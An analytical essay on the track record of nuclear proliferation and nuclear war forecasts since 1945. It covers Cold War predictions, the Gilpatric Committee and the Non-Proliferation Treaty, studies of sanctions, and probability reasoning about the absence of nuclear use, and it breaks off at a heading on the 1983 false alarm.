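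The political scientist Fettweis (2019) collects several forecasts of this kind from after the Cold War in *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age*. The strategist Paul Bracken called the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 "the turning point", after which he expected other Asian countries to break free of Western controls. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard warned that if North Korea were accepted as a nuclear state, South Korea and Japan would have their own nuclear weapons by the end of the decade. No wave of new nuclear states followed in either case. Fettweis points out that the world learned little from the 1998 tests, because both countries were already known to have the bomb.

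A related mistake is to read a single test as the start of a trend. China's test in October 1964 looked ominous. The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, describes Mao's China as more of a rogue state than Iraq, Iran or North Korea ever was, because it had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India, and talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. Some American officials wanted to attack its nuclear sites. Others, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, thought proliferation so inevitable that the United States might as well give bombs to friendly countries such as India and Japan. The feared "tipping point" in Japan, Australia and Indonesia never came. China built few weapons, and within a decade it was working with the United States against the Soviet Union.

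Extending the past rate would have given a forecast of 1.6 new nuclear states over the next decade before the test, and 2.1 after it. The test was a good reason to watch India more closely, but not to expect many new nuclear states. The intelligence agencies mostly showed this restraint in their short list of 1966, but they overreacted to India's later test with a much longer list in December 1975.

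Pelopidas traces much of this to the word "proliferation". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in April 1961, when people had been talking about "dissemination" or the "Nth country problem". Biologists used it for cells that multiply by division, and later for cancer. Pelopidas thinks that because cells divide without anyone deciding they should, the word led experts to imagine that nuclear weapons spread by themselves and to forget that governments decide whether to build them.

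The dates don't fit this explanation well. Kennedy's debate, the National Planning Association's study and Snow's speech all came in 1960, before Wohlstetter used the word. The best forecast of the period, the Estimate of June 1963, uses the word "proliferation" in its title. Pelopidas grants that the metaphor was not the only source of the paradigm. He is more convincing when he argues that the paradigm survives because experts remember being surprised by countries that got the bomb, but not by countries that didn't. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its weapons, American intelligence agencies stayed suspicious long after inspectors had finished. When American troops found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria.

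### Reasons to warn

A forecaster who wants to change policy has a motive to exaggerate. Snow, for example, wanted a test ban, and Kennedy was seeking votes. Fettweis, who also says that fear sells books, suspects that some writers on the dangers after the Cold War knew they were exaggerating but thought they had to in order to "shock society into awareness".

If the wish to rouse the public made forecasts gloomier, public forecasts should have been gloomier than secret ones. This was true in 1963, when Kennedy's public figures were higher than those in McNamara's secret memorandum, and those in the secret Estimate were lower still. But the CIA's pessimism in 1975 was also secret, so campaigning can't explain all of the pessimism.

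Officials also have a good reason to dwell on bad outcomes. The historian DeGroot, in *Dismissing Doomsday*, quotes McNamara's view that a strategic planner "must prepare for the worst plausible case" and not just the most probable one. That is sensible advice for guarding against disaster, but a number produced for that purpose is not a best guess. When a planner's worst case appears in a speech or newspaper without that label, it looks like an alarmist forecast, even though nobody predicted it.

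Forecasters of nuclear war also lose little credibility when they are wrong. Tucker attributes this to the event being too catastrophic to happen twice, so people don't hold a poor record against those who warn of it. A weather forecaster who predicted a storm every day would soon lose his audience, but someone who warns of nuclear war can always say "not yet", and people have good reason to keep listening because even one such war would be disastrous.

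Gavin argues that the United States feared other countries' bombs more because they would deter it and limit its freedom to act than because they might start a nuclear war. This explains why it put pressure on friends such as France, South Korea and Taiwan as well as on enemies. His argument is a good explanation of American policy but a weaker one of the forecasts, because a government that dislikes proliferation for selfish reasons still benefits from knowing how much of it to expect.

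### Mueller, Gavin and Solingen

Mueller's case in *Atomic Obsession* is the most ambitious because he attributes the failed forecasts of both war and proliferation to the same error. He thinks experts greatly overestimated how useful nuclear weapons are. Most leaders who considered getting them found, in Mueller's words, that they are "dangerous, distasteful, costly, and likely to rile the neighbors". He also thinks forecasters underestimated how much money and organisation a bomb requires, and so overestimated countries' ability to build one as well as their intention to. He argues that the great powers had little wish to fight another world war, with or without nuclear weapons, so the weapons had little to deter.

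This explanation fits the slow spread of the bomb well, and it also fits the hopeful forecasts, which alarmism alone would not explain. Tucker recalls early predictions that atomic weapons would make small states the equals of large ones, or would abolish war. In *Or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying*, a review of Mueller's book, the political scientist Jervis (2009) recalls that others expected nuclear electricity too cheap to meter and harbours dug with nuclear explosives. Tucker's summary is that "continuity has prevailed over most forecasts of change".

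Mueller's argument is weaker on the risk of war. In an essay on the Cato Institute's website, he lists the feared disasters, from accidental war to nuclear terrorism, and says that none has happened, so either we have been extraordinarily lucky or people overstated the risks. Jervis's review raises a third possibility, that statesmen reduced the risks through deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mueller thinks that peace came from the general course of history and that policy mostly hindered it. Jervis calls the choice between these two explanations "a central and rarely asked question". The failure of the forecasts doesn't settle it, because they would have failed under either explanation.

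DeGroot is more sympathetic. He says the book made him feel slightly better about the world his children will inherit, but he thinks Mueller fights one obsession with another and overstates his case. He is also uneasy about relying on deterrence when some leaders are far from logical. His own summary exaggerates the forecasters' error, which is easy to do in such arguments. He writes that there would be about 40 nuclear powers today if the old warnings had been correct, eight more than even Beaton suggested.

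People often cite Gavin alongside Mueller, but the two disagree about how great the danger of nuclear war was. When Mueller (2010) reviewed an earlier article by Gavin, he agreed that fears of proliferation tipping points had not been borne out for decades and that China had become less aggressive after getting the bomb. But he objected that Gavin took the dangers of the Cold War too seriously, and compared the era's nuclear hysteria to farce. Gavin thinks a full-scale nuclear war was "terrifyingly plausible" at times in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and that declassified documents show that several crises were more dangerous than people knew. If he is right, the forecasters of proliferation exaggerated, but some people who feared war in 1960 may have judged the risk about right.

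Gavin also denies that the long peace proves deterrence works, because it is hard to show why something didn't happen. In his conclusion he mostly urges humility, arguing that experts have an "abysmal record" of explaining and predicting nuclear politics and that historians can't supply a theory that would do better.

The political scientist Etel Solingen (2018) reaches a similar view about proliferation. *Nuclear Proliferation* uses East Asia, where many predictions have failed, as a test. She argues that scholars now understand more because they look beyond military threats to the global economy, international norms and what rulers need to do to stay in power. A government that depends on foreign trade and investment, for example, has more to lose by building a bomb. But she doubts that a single theory that can predict proliferation is within reach. Her doubt also applies to optimistic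 forecasts. Mueller's claim that proliferation is "unlikely to accelerate" is one of these, and her argument gives no reason to trust it more than the others.

### A list of failures is not a sample

Mueller collected his quotations to show how alarmed people had been. The quotations prove that eminent people made such forecasts, but not that most experts agreed with them. If only 5% of a thousand strategists had been sure that war was coming, a collector could still have quoted 50 of them.

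Gloomy forecasts got more publicity than calm ones. The press is more likely to report a prediction of certain disaster than one of "a small chance", Bundy's phrase in 1978. Governments also kept some of the calmest forecasts secret. Millions of people could hear Kennedy's figures on television in October 1960, but the previous month's Estimate, which implied far fewer nuclear states, stayed classified. Forecasts that were too low, such as the one for the first Soviet bomb, rarely appear on lists of nuclear prophecies because they don't fit the story that forecasters were too gloomy.

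Calm forecasts are easy to find. Jervis notes that Bernard Brodie, the founder of American thinking about nuclear deterrence, believed by 1946 that stable deterrence was possible, while officials such as the diplomat George Kennan doubted that the Cold War could last long without starting a world war or undermining American society. Beaton and Maddox expected restraint from most of the countries they studied in 1962, and the Georgetown group of 1985 saw no great rise in the danger.

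The clearest example is Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Future* (1983), a short book with the same title as Tucker's later paper. Mandelbaum predicted that the superpowers would go on deterring each other. According to a hostile review in the conservative magazine Chronicles, he thought Armageddon and disarmament were both unlikely. He believed no political goal was worth a full nuclear exchange, and that large arsenals did not necessarily make war more likely, since a small arsenal would be a more tempting target than a large one.

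Mandelbaum had been more specific in June 1982, when The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, asked him and the historian Martin Sherwin whether they expected a nuclear explosion in their lifetimes. In the article, *Deterrence, the 'Freeze,' the Future*, Sherwin called himself a pessimist, but Mandelbaum said the chance of either superpower using a nuclear weapon against the other was small. He thought the next nuclear war would probably be between lesser powers outside Europe, but that even this was "perhaps not as likely as we might imagine".

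Mandelbaum was right about the rivalry he was writing about, which ended in 1991 without nuclear use. If "small" meant 5%, his Brier score is 0.0025. But he did not foresee how the rivalry would end. He wrote that formal agreements were, on the whole, not possible on issues such as the political organisation of Europe, but in 1990 the four powers that had occupied Germany signed a treaty on its unification. His forecast may also have rested more on temperament than on evidence. He told the Crimson that he might only be describing his "outlook on life", and that he couldn't have written about the risk so academically if he hadn't believed it was small.

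The *Chronicles* reviewer thought him dangerously complacent and calculated that the Soviet Union had twice the force it needed to destroy America's land-based missiles. Hawks made alarming forecasts too, though lists of failed nuclear prophecies usually feature scientists and peace campaigners. The historian Schroeder (1985), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply to History?*, criticised both camps for assuming that whatever can go wrong will. Doves thought nuclear war was inevitable without disarmament, and hawks thought the Soviet Union would seize any chance of a successful first strike.

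Schroeder wrote his article after a mathematician told him that the laws of probability guaranteed a nuclear war. He replied that the risk was not constant, because the worst confrontations, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, were in the past, and the great powers now fought to limit wars rather than to win them decisively. By his count, the great-power peace became the longest in modern history in May 1984. He concluded that the most dangerous period was over and that peace could last indefinitely "with wisdom and prudence". This has held up so far, but it can't be scored because it has no deadline and its condition is so loose. He didn't know that a Soviet warning system had falsely reported an American missile attack in September 1983, because the incident became public only in the 1990s.

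Choosing calm forecasts because they proved right would also give a biased sample. Surveys are a better guide because their organisers chose the respondents before the outcome was known. They suggest that the famous forecasts of proliferation were typical in predicting too many nuclear states, though their numbers were often extreme. The experts polled by *Next* in 1980 and by Lugar in 2005 also expected too many. The famous forecasts of war look less typical. The Harvard-MIT panel of 1974 called nuclear war likely, but most other groups of experts did not.

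A fair sample would start with a list of sources chosen in advance, such as every issue of certain journals and newspapers from 1945 to 1991, in Russian, French and Chinese as well as English, together with the declassified government estimates. Researchers would take every forecast in those sources, or a random selection. Before anyone scored the forecasts, people who didn't know who had made them would record each one's event, deadline, probability and conditions. Even this would miss the many experts who expected nothing much to happen and so never wrote a forecast.

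Nobody seems to have drawn a sample that would show whether the quoted forecasts are typical. Yusuf discusses selected examples, Pelopidas counts states rather than forecasts, and Tetlock's surveys began only in 1988. The easiest place to start would be the National Intelligence Estimates on proliferation, because a researcher could score the whole series instead of choosing from it. But the CIA still withholds some passages, and scoring the series would do little to show whether the quoted forecasts of war were typical.

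## Whether the warnings helped to prevent what they foretold

A self-defeating forecast causes people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in 1936. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) mentions it only as the opposite of a prophecy that comes true because people believe it, but Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies works for both kinds. The test is whether people would have acted differently, and so changed the outcome, if they had believed something else.

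To show that a nuclear warning defeated itself, one has to establish three things:

1. Governments heard the warning and took it seriously.
2. It led them to adopt a policy they would not otherwise have adopted.
3. The policy stopped something that would otherwise have happened.

A warning helped to prevent what it foretold only if leaders believed it, changed their plans because of it, and achieved something by doing so. Each of these needs its own evidence, since a president can believe a warning and do what he had planned anyway, or act on it and achieve nothing. Even if all three are true, the forecast may still have been too high. For example, if a forecaster predicted ten new nuclear states, two appeared, and policy stopped three more, there would have been only five without the policy.

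### From tolerance to prevention

The best-documented example is the change in American policy on proliferation between the late 1950s and 1968. At first the policy was relaxed. In October 1957 Treasury officials suggested threatening to cut France's military aid because of its bomb programme, and President Eisenhower replied that this would be "a very grave mistake", according to the National Security Council's record of the meeting. Two years later he told the Council that the United States might give West Germany nuclear information to help it develop its own weapons. He could imagine nothing worse than Israel and Egypt having the bomb, but he thought NATO allies were different.

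Kennedy was more worried. In June 1961 he told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that without a test ban there might be ten or even fifteen nuclear powers in a few years. But he did not oppose every new arsenal. In March 1963 he told reporters that the prospect of more nuclear powers haunted him, yet four months later he said he did not want an agreement with Moscow to stop the United States from giving weapons to France.

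The test ban that followed in August probably stopped no country from building nuclear weapons. India, Israel and South Africa all joined it and later built them. India tested its device underground, which the treaty allowed, and the other two built theirs without a confirmed test. The treaty's indirect effect may have been larger, because it showed that Washington and Moscow could reach an agreement on nuclear weapons.

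As late as June 1964, Secretary of State Rusk asked whether the government had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons if China got them. Two months later, officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued in a draft position paper for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expected a Chinese test to push other countries into building bombs, and warned of a world with "ten and then possibly twenty" nuclear states. They wanted Washington to lobby individual countries, restrict exports and negotiate a treaty with the Soviet Union.

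The main obstacle to a treaty was the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles under joint control. Soviet leaders would not sign while the plan was under consideration, because they thought it would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. Many American officials wanted the fleet anyway, to hold the alliance together and to keep West Germany from building its own bomb.

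After China's test in October 1964, President Johnson asked for a "higher-level, harder look" at proliferation and appointed a committee of outside advisers under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. At its first meeting, Gilpatric reported that people in the government were asking whether proliferation was inevitable and, in some cases, desirable. Gavin, who has studied Gilpatric's papers, writes that most policymakers had thought they could do little about it, partly because pressing France had led only to mistrust.

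The advisers considered four policies and chose to accept substantial sacrifices and risks to prevent proliferation. They rejected the other three: accepting proliferation or even helping some countries along, continuing to oppose it where that took little sacrifice, and putting prevention above every other aim of foreign policy. In January 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, usually called the Gilpatric Committee, told Johnson that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It said an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off a chain reaction in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and thought it unrealistic to hope that West Germany would then hold back. It warned that unless the government took "energetic and comprehensive steps", the number of countries with weapons programmes would grow ever faster, possibly within months.

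Its members recommended a non-proliferation treaty, a ban on all nuclear tests and zones free of nuclear weapons. They also proposed helping India with prestigious scientific projects and, if necessary, promising American action if someone attacked it with nuclear weapons. Israel would lose its American assurances if it built a bomb. The government would prepare economic penalties strong enough to reverse a decision to build one. The members admitted that all this might fail.

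Johnson gave up the fleet, known as the MLF, and in July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gavin credits the committee and Johnson's personal intervention with the policy change that led to the treaty. There is good evidence that fear of proliferation influenced the decision. State Department officials, for example, wrote in a December 1964 paper that even a small chance of halting proliferation "may be worth a dozen MLFs".

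Still, the treaty came three and a half years after the report, and fear of a chain reaction is not the only explanation for it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers wanted to keep their allies dependent, after France and China had used their bombs to act independently. Another scholar, Dane Swango, thinks the treaty was aimed mainly at West Germany and India. Both explanations could be true even if nobody believed in a world of 20 nuclear states. The Chinese test also seems to have influenced Johnson more than any forecast did, since the agency's warning in August had not settled the argument.

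Some warnings may even have made nuclear spread more likely. Rusk's idea of arming India and Japan made sense only if proliferation was coming anyway. People who are told that something will happen unless they act have a reason to try to prevent it, but a forecast that it will happen regardless encourages them to adapt. The committee had to reject the forecast that proliferation was inevitable before it could recommend prevention.

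### Why particular states stopped

Whether the new policy worked depends on what would have happened without it. In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that no country except India built a nuclear arsenal in response to China's test, largely because American officials foresaw the danger and worked to prevent it. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes him as saying that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards the bomb after the test, and that American efforts were important in stopping the last three. If he is right, the committee's fear of more weapons programmes was partly correct, even though only India went on to build an arsenal.

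West Germany is one of the stronger cases for American pressure. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studied the country's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that promises of protection were not enough. The United States also had to threaten to withdraw that protection if West Germany went ahead. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the evidence convincing and points out that West Germany was interested in the bomb even with hundreds of thousands of American troops and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But he adds that Johnson's decision to abandon the fleet seems to have led West German leaders to consider a bomb again for a time, even though it opened the way to the treaty.

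It is less clear that forecasts of widespread proliferation led to the pressure on West Germany. Kennedy opposed a West German bomb because he feared instability on the front line of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union fiercely objected to one. Washington would have had good reasons to stop West Germany even if nobody had predicted 25 nuclear states.

*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) uses South Korea to show how hard it is to end a nuclear weapons programme for good. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed South Korea into ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty and seemed to have shut down the country's weapons work. President Carter then planned to withdraw all American ground troops. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could remove the temptation to build a bomb by protecting South Korea with its nuclear weapons,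 as it did Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that protection. Carter dropped the withdrawal, and South Korea never built a bomb, but it went on breaking inspection rules into the early 1980s.

Lanoszka concludes that allies judge a promise of protection mainly by the troops that back it. If so, the United States helped to revive the interest in nuclear weapons that it then had to suppress. He also calls South Korea an easy target because of the state of its programme, so American pressure may have stopped a programme that was still far from producing a bomb.

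According to the Nautilus Institute's *Military Aspects of a Study*, Taiwan began its weapons programme in 1967, after China's test. American pressure in the 1970s made it stop, but it later resumed some of the work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington made Taiwan close its main research reactor. This is better evidence than a single halt, because the relapse shows that some people in power still wanted the option when the pressure eased. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that the threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

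Domestic politics explains most of Sweden's decision not to build a bomb. The women's federation of the governing Social Democratic Party publicly opposed a Swedish bomb in 1956, and the government kept postponing a decision. Many military officers began to fear that the bomb would take money from aircraft and ships. The United States encouraged restraint, partly by offering cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully. But support for a bomb was already fading by 1965, when the Gilpatric Committee named Sweden among the countries to press into a nonproliferation treaty. When Sweden signed the treaty in 1968, it was mostly confirming a choice it had already made.

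Argentina and Brazil are harder to judge, because historians disagree about whether either government wanted a bomb or only the ability to build one. Both refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Argentine critics called "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Both also learned to enrich uranium in plants that international inspectors did not visit. In 1977 Carter tried and failed to stop West Germany from selling Brazil nuclear technology, and the Brazilian armed forces soon began their own secret programme.

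Argentina and Brazil moved away from nuclear weapons after their military governments fell, in 1983 and 1985 respectively. Their new presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they agreed to mutual inspections. Argentina didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995 and Brazil until 1998, so membership can't have caused the change. Export controls probably slowed both programmes, but the countries' reconciliation explains the timing better.

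### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have also compared large numbers of countries. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want the bomb. If only the other 80 join, no member will start a weapons programme, and the treaty will look perfectly effective even though it changed no one's behaviour.

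Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then used this and other characteristics to match country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for countries outside the treaty and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference. But matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though smaller ones could still make the treaty look more effective than it was.

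The data are also uncertain. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their findings. Because there are so few programmes to study, changing a few dates can affect the results. The political scientist Mark Bell later found that most quantitative studies explain proliferation poorly and fail to predict cases outside their own data. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, welcomes Bell's article and notes that other experts have reached similar conclusions.

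The main study of sanctions is Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and draws on a new list of American sanctions. Miller found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred countries from starting. Governments that would suffer most from sanctions avoid provoking them, so the United States ends up punishing mainly isolated regimes that can withstand them. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

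Sanctions may not explain all of this steep fall, because after 1980 the Cold War also ended and several military governments that had wanted nuclear technology gave way to civilian ones. Lanoszka also objects that American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so it is doubtful that other governments could have learned much from it.

Promises of protection have a weaker record on their own. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway. The promises may still have helped, because the United States tended to protect countries that faced serious threats, and those countries might have wanted nuclear weapons even more without its help.

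### How much could policy have prevented?

The opposing view is that the policies get credit for what would have happened anyway. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises several scholars' argument that countries join the treaty because they don't want the bomb. More than 190 countries have signed it, but Bleek found only about 31 that had ever explored a weapons programme, so for most of the others there was probably nothing to prevent.

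The article still concludes that the treaty probably helped. International inspections make secret work easier to detect and give other governments evidence to act on. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test. But the inspections have missed a great deal. After the Gulf War in 1991, investigators found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been perhaps less than a year from a test.

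The intelligence agencies' accurate forecast of June 1963 is further evidence against a large effect in the first decade, because they made it before the Gilpatric Committee met. If the new policies prevented a wave of bombs before 1973, the agencies were right only by luck. But they may have assumed that Washington would keep discouraging its allies from building their own bombs, and their forecast is not evidence about what the policies achieved later.

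The highest forecasts were too high even on a generous estimate of what policy prevented. If West Germany, Japan, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea would all have had the bomb by 1975 without American pressure, which is very unlikely for South Korea, the total would have been 11 instead of six. Kennedy had spoken of 15 or 20. To reach even his lower figure, four more countries would have had to build bombs in response within the same few years. Beaton's figure of 32 for 1995 would have required success by every country that ever explored a weapon, plus one that never did.

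The warnings probably helped to prevent some proliferation. They influenced American policy, and it is reasonable to guess that this policy kept a few countries from building bombs. That would be a considerable achievement, but it accounts for only part of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome.

### An excuse that fits any forecast

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that people listened to the warning. Someone who had picked the number 25 at random could use the same defence, so it deserves attention only if it could have been shown to be false.

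One safeguard is to state a forecast's conditions in advance and in detail. Snow and Kennedy attached conditions to their forecasts, but neither explained how much proliferation a test ban would prevent, or where. The Gilpatric Committee came closer, because it named both the countries and the measures. Governments carried out only part of its programme. They never brought a ban on all tests into force, and the superpowers' arms race continued. India got no formal security guarantee, and Israel built a bomb and kept its American support. Yet the chain reaction of proliferation that the committee expected did not follow. Either the measures that governments did take were enough, or the danger was smaller than the committee thought.

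Researchers can also compare countries that faced different amounts of pressure. If pressure works, the countries that depended most on the United States should have held back most often. Miller found this pattern in his data, and individual cases broadly fit it. Taiwan and South Korea depended heavily on American protection and stopped their weapons programmes, while India and South Africa depended on it much less and continued. Pakistan acquired a weapon by 1987, after pressure on it had eased. The United States had cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's nuclear programme, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of pressure, because countries that depend on the United States for protection often depend on foreign trade as well, which gives them another reason to avoid a bomb.

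A further test may be under way. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and Rodgers credit the low number of nuclear states largely to treaties, American security guarantees and penalties, and argue that declining American influence is weakening all three. If they are right, new weapons programmes should appear first in the countries that relied most on American protection. If the guarantees weaken a great deal and no such programmes follow, that will strengthen the case that most countries never wanted the bomb.

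### Nuclear war

The evidence that warnings worked is much weaker for nuclear war. Leaders heard them, and some took measures that should have made war less likely. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. Nobody knows whether either measure prevented a war, and both also had causes other than the warnings. Kennedy wanted the locks because European allies had effective control of some American weapons, and the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, when slow communication had been an obvious danger.

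Biggs's test also requires separating the belief that nuclear war would be terrible from the belief that it is likely. A leader who knows what a hydrogen bomb does to a city has a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, whether or not he thinks one is likely. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. If the film influenced him, it did so by showing what a nuclear war would be like. Kennedy and Khrushchev would have known in 1962 what their weapons could do even if Snow had never said that bombs would go off by 1970.

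Researchers studying proliferation can compare dozens of countries and read what their leaders said when they gave up the bomb, but those studying nuclear war have only one history of superpower relations to examine, and no single decision to avoid war. Gavin notes that scholars still disagree about what caused the First World War, despite having millions of pages of documents. He thinks the costly policies that followed the nuclear warnings may have prevented a tragedy, but considers this hard to prove or disprove.

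The warnings may not have reduced the risk. Biggs's examples of self-fulfilling prophecies include a conflict in which one side believes the other is aggressive, attacks first and so provokes the attack it feared. A government convinced that nuclear war was coming would have had a similar motive to strike first. The warnings may have made some leaders more careful and others more inclined to prepare for a first strike, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

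## What the absence of nuclear war says about how likely it was

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but that does not mean nuclear war was never likely. Someone who plays Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver and survives still took a one-in-six risk of dying. People can observe whether a war happened but not how probable it was, so any claim about its probability needs further argument.

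The record is still evidence that the risk was low, because 81 years without nuclear use would have been less likely if the risk had been high. The strength of that evidence depends on which levels of risk one compares.

### Which risks the record counts against

If the chance of nuclear weapons being used in war was *h* every year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without any use was (1 − *h*)⁸¹.

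| Annual hazard | Chance of no use in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02%, or about 1 in 5,000 |

The likelihood ratio compares two hazards by dividing the probability of the evidence under one by its probability under the other. The actual record, with no nuclear war, was about 28 times as probable at a hazard of 1% a year as at 5%, and more than 2,000 times as probable at 1% as at 10%.

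Snow's deadline implied a risk of about 26% a year. His forecast covered only the 1960s, so it is fairer to test it on those ten years than on all 81, which would have been practically impossible to get through without an explosion at that rate. The chance of no explosion in ten years was 90% if the annual risk was 1%, and 5% if it was 26%, a ratio of 18 to 1. A reader who had thought the two annual risks equally believable in 1960 should have given the lower one a probability of about 95% by the end of 1970.

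The record helps much less in choosing between low hazards. It was only about twice as probable under a hazard of 0.1% a year as under one of 1%, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 68%. The choice matters because over the next century a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 10% chance of nuclear use, while 1% a year adds up to 63%. Most expert estimates since the Cold War imply a hazard between 0.05% and 2% a year, and we can't tell from the absence of war which of those experts were right.

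### A risk that rose and fell

The risk of nuclear use varied from year to year, but the chance of avoiding it throughout depends roughly on the sum of the yearly risks, however they are spread. If the risk was 30% in 1962 and 0.2% in each of the other 80 years, the chance of no nuclear use was about 60%. A steady risk with the same average, 0.57% a year, gives about 63%. Nobody can tell from the record which of these histories is correct, though in every year except 1962 the risk in the first is about a third of the risk in the second.

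Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, has tried for many years to estimate the risk of nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), he writes that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that would be a rise from about 1% a year to about 17%.

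Hellman argues that near misses can reveal more about the risk of nuclear war than the fact that none occurred. He compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means peace and heads means war. A long run of tails leaves the chance of heads uncertain, but if the coin teetered on its edge before falling, that suggests heads was a real possibility. He also cites the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. By then its tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of ordinary airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, which is also how the fatal crash began.

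The comparison with Concorde shows why near misses matter and why they are hard to use. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the later steps of the Concorde accident from fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft, but nobody has similar data on how often a nuclear crisis ends in nuclear war. Hellman suggests using war games and the outbreak of the First World War to estimate this, but players in a war game know that nobody will die, and the leaders of 1914 had no nuclear weapons to fear.

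### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and after several tense days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade the island.

Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviet Union going to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, traces the remark to a book by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter. Kennedy didn't specify nuclear war, though Scouras thinks a conventional war would probably have turned nuclear. McGeorge Bundy, 26 years later, put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while McNamara remembered fearing that he would not live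 to see another Saturday.

Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates of the chance of nuclear war in the same crisis differed by a factor of up to 50. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence about whose estimate was closer. It had a 99% chance if Bundy was right and a 50% to 67% chance if Kennedy was, so it favours Bundy by at most two to one.

All these figures were impressions, and the Americans did not know some important facts. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade, unaware that the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. They also did not know that Soviet submarines near the blockade carried nuclear torpedoes.

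On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force one of these submarines to surface. According to one account, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a launch, because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. That is a weak basis for a probability, and *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which Arkhipov calmed the captain down but the submarine was never close to firing.

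The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without the required permission from their commander, killing the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the missile site that fired if this happened, but Kennedy decided against it.

### The false alarm of September 1983

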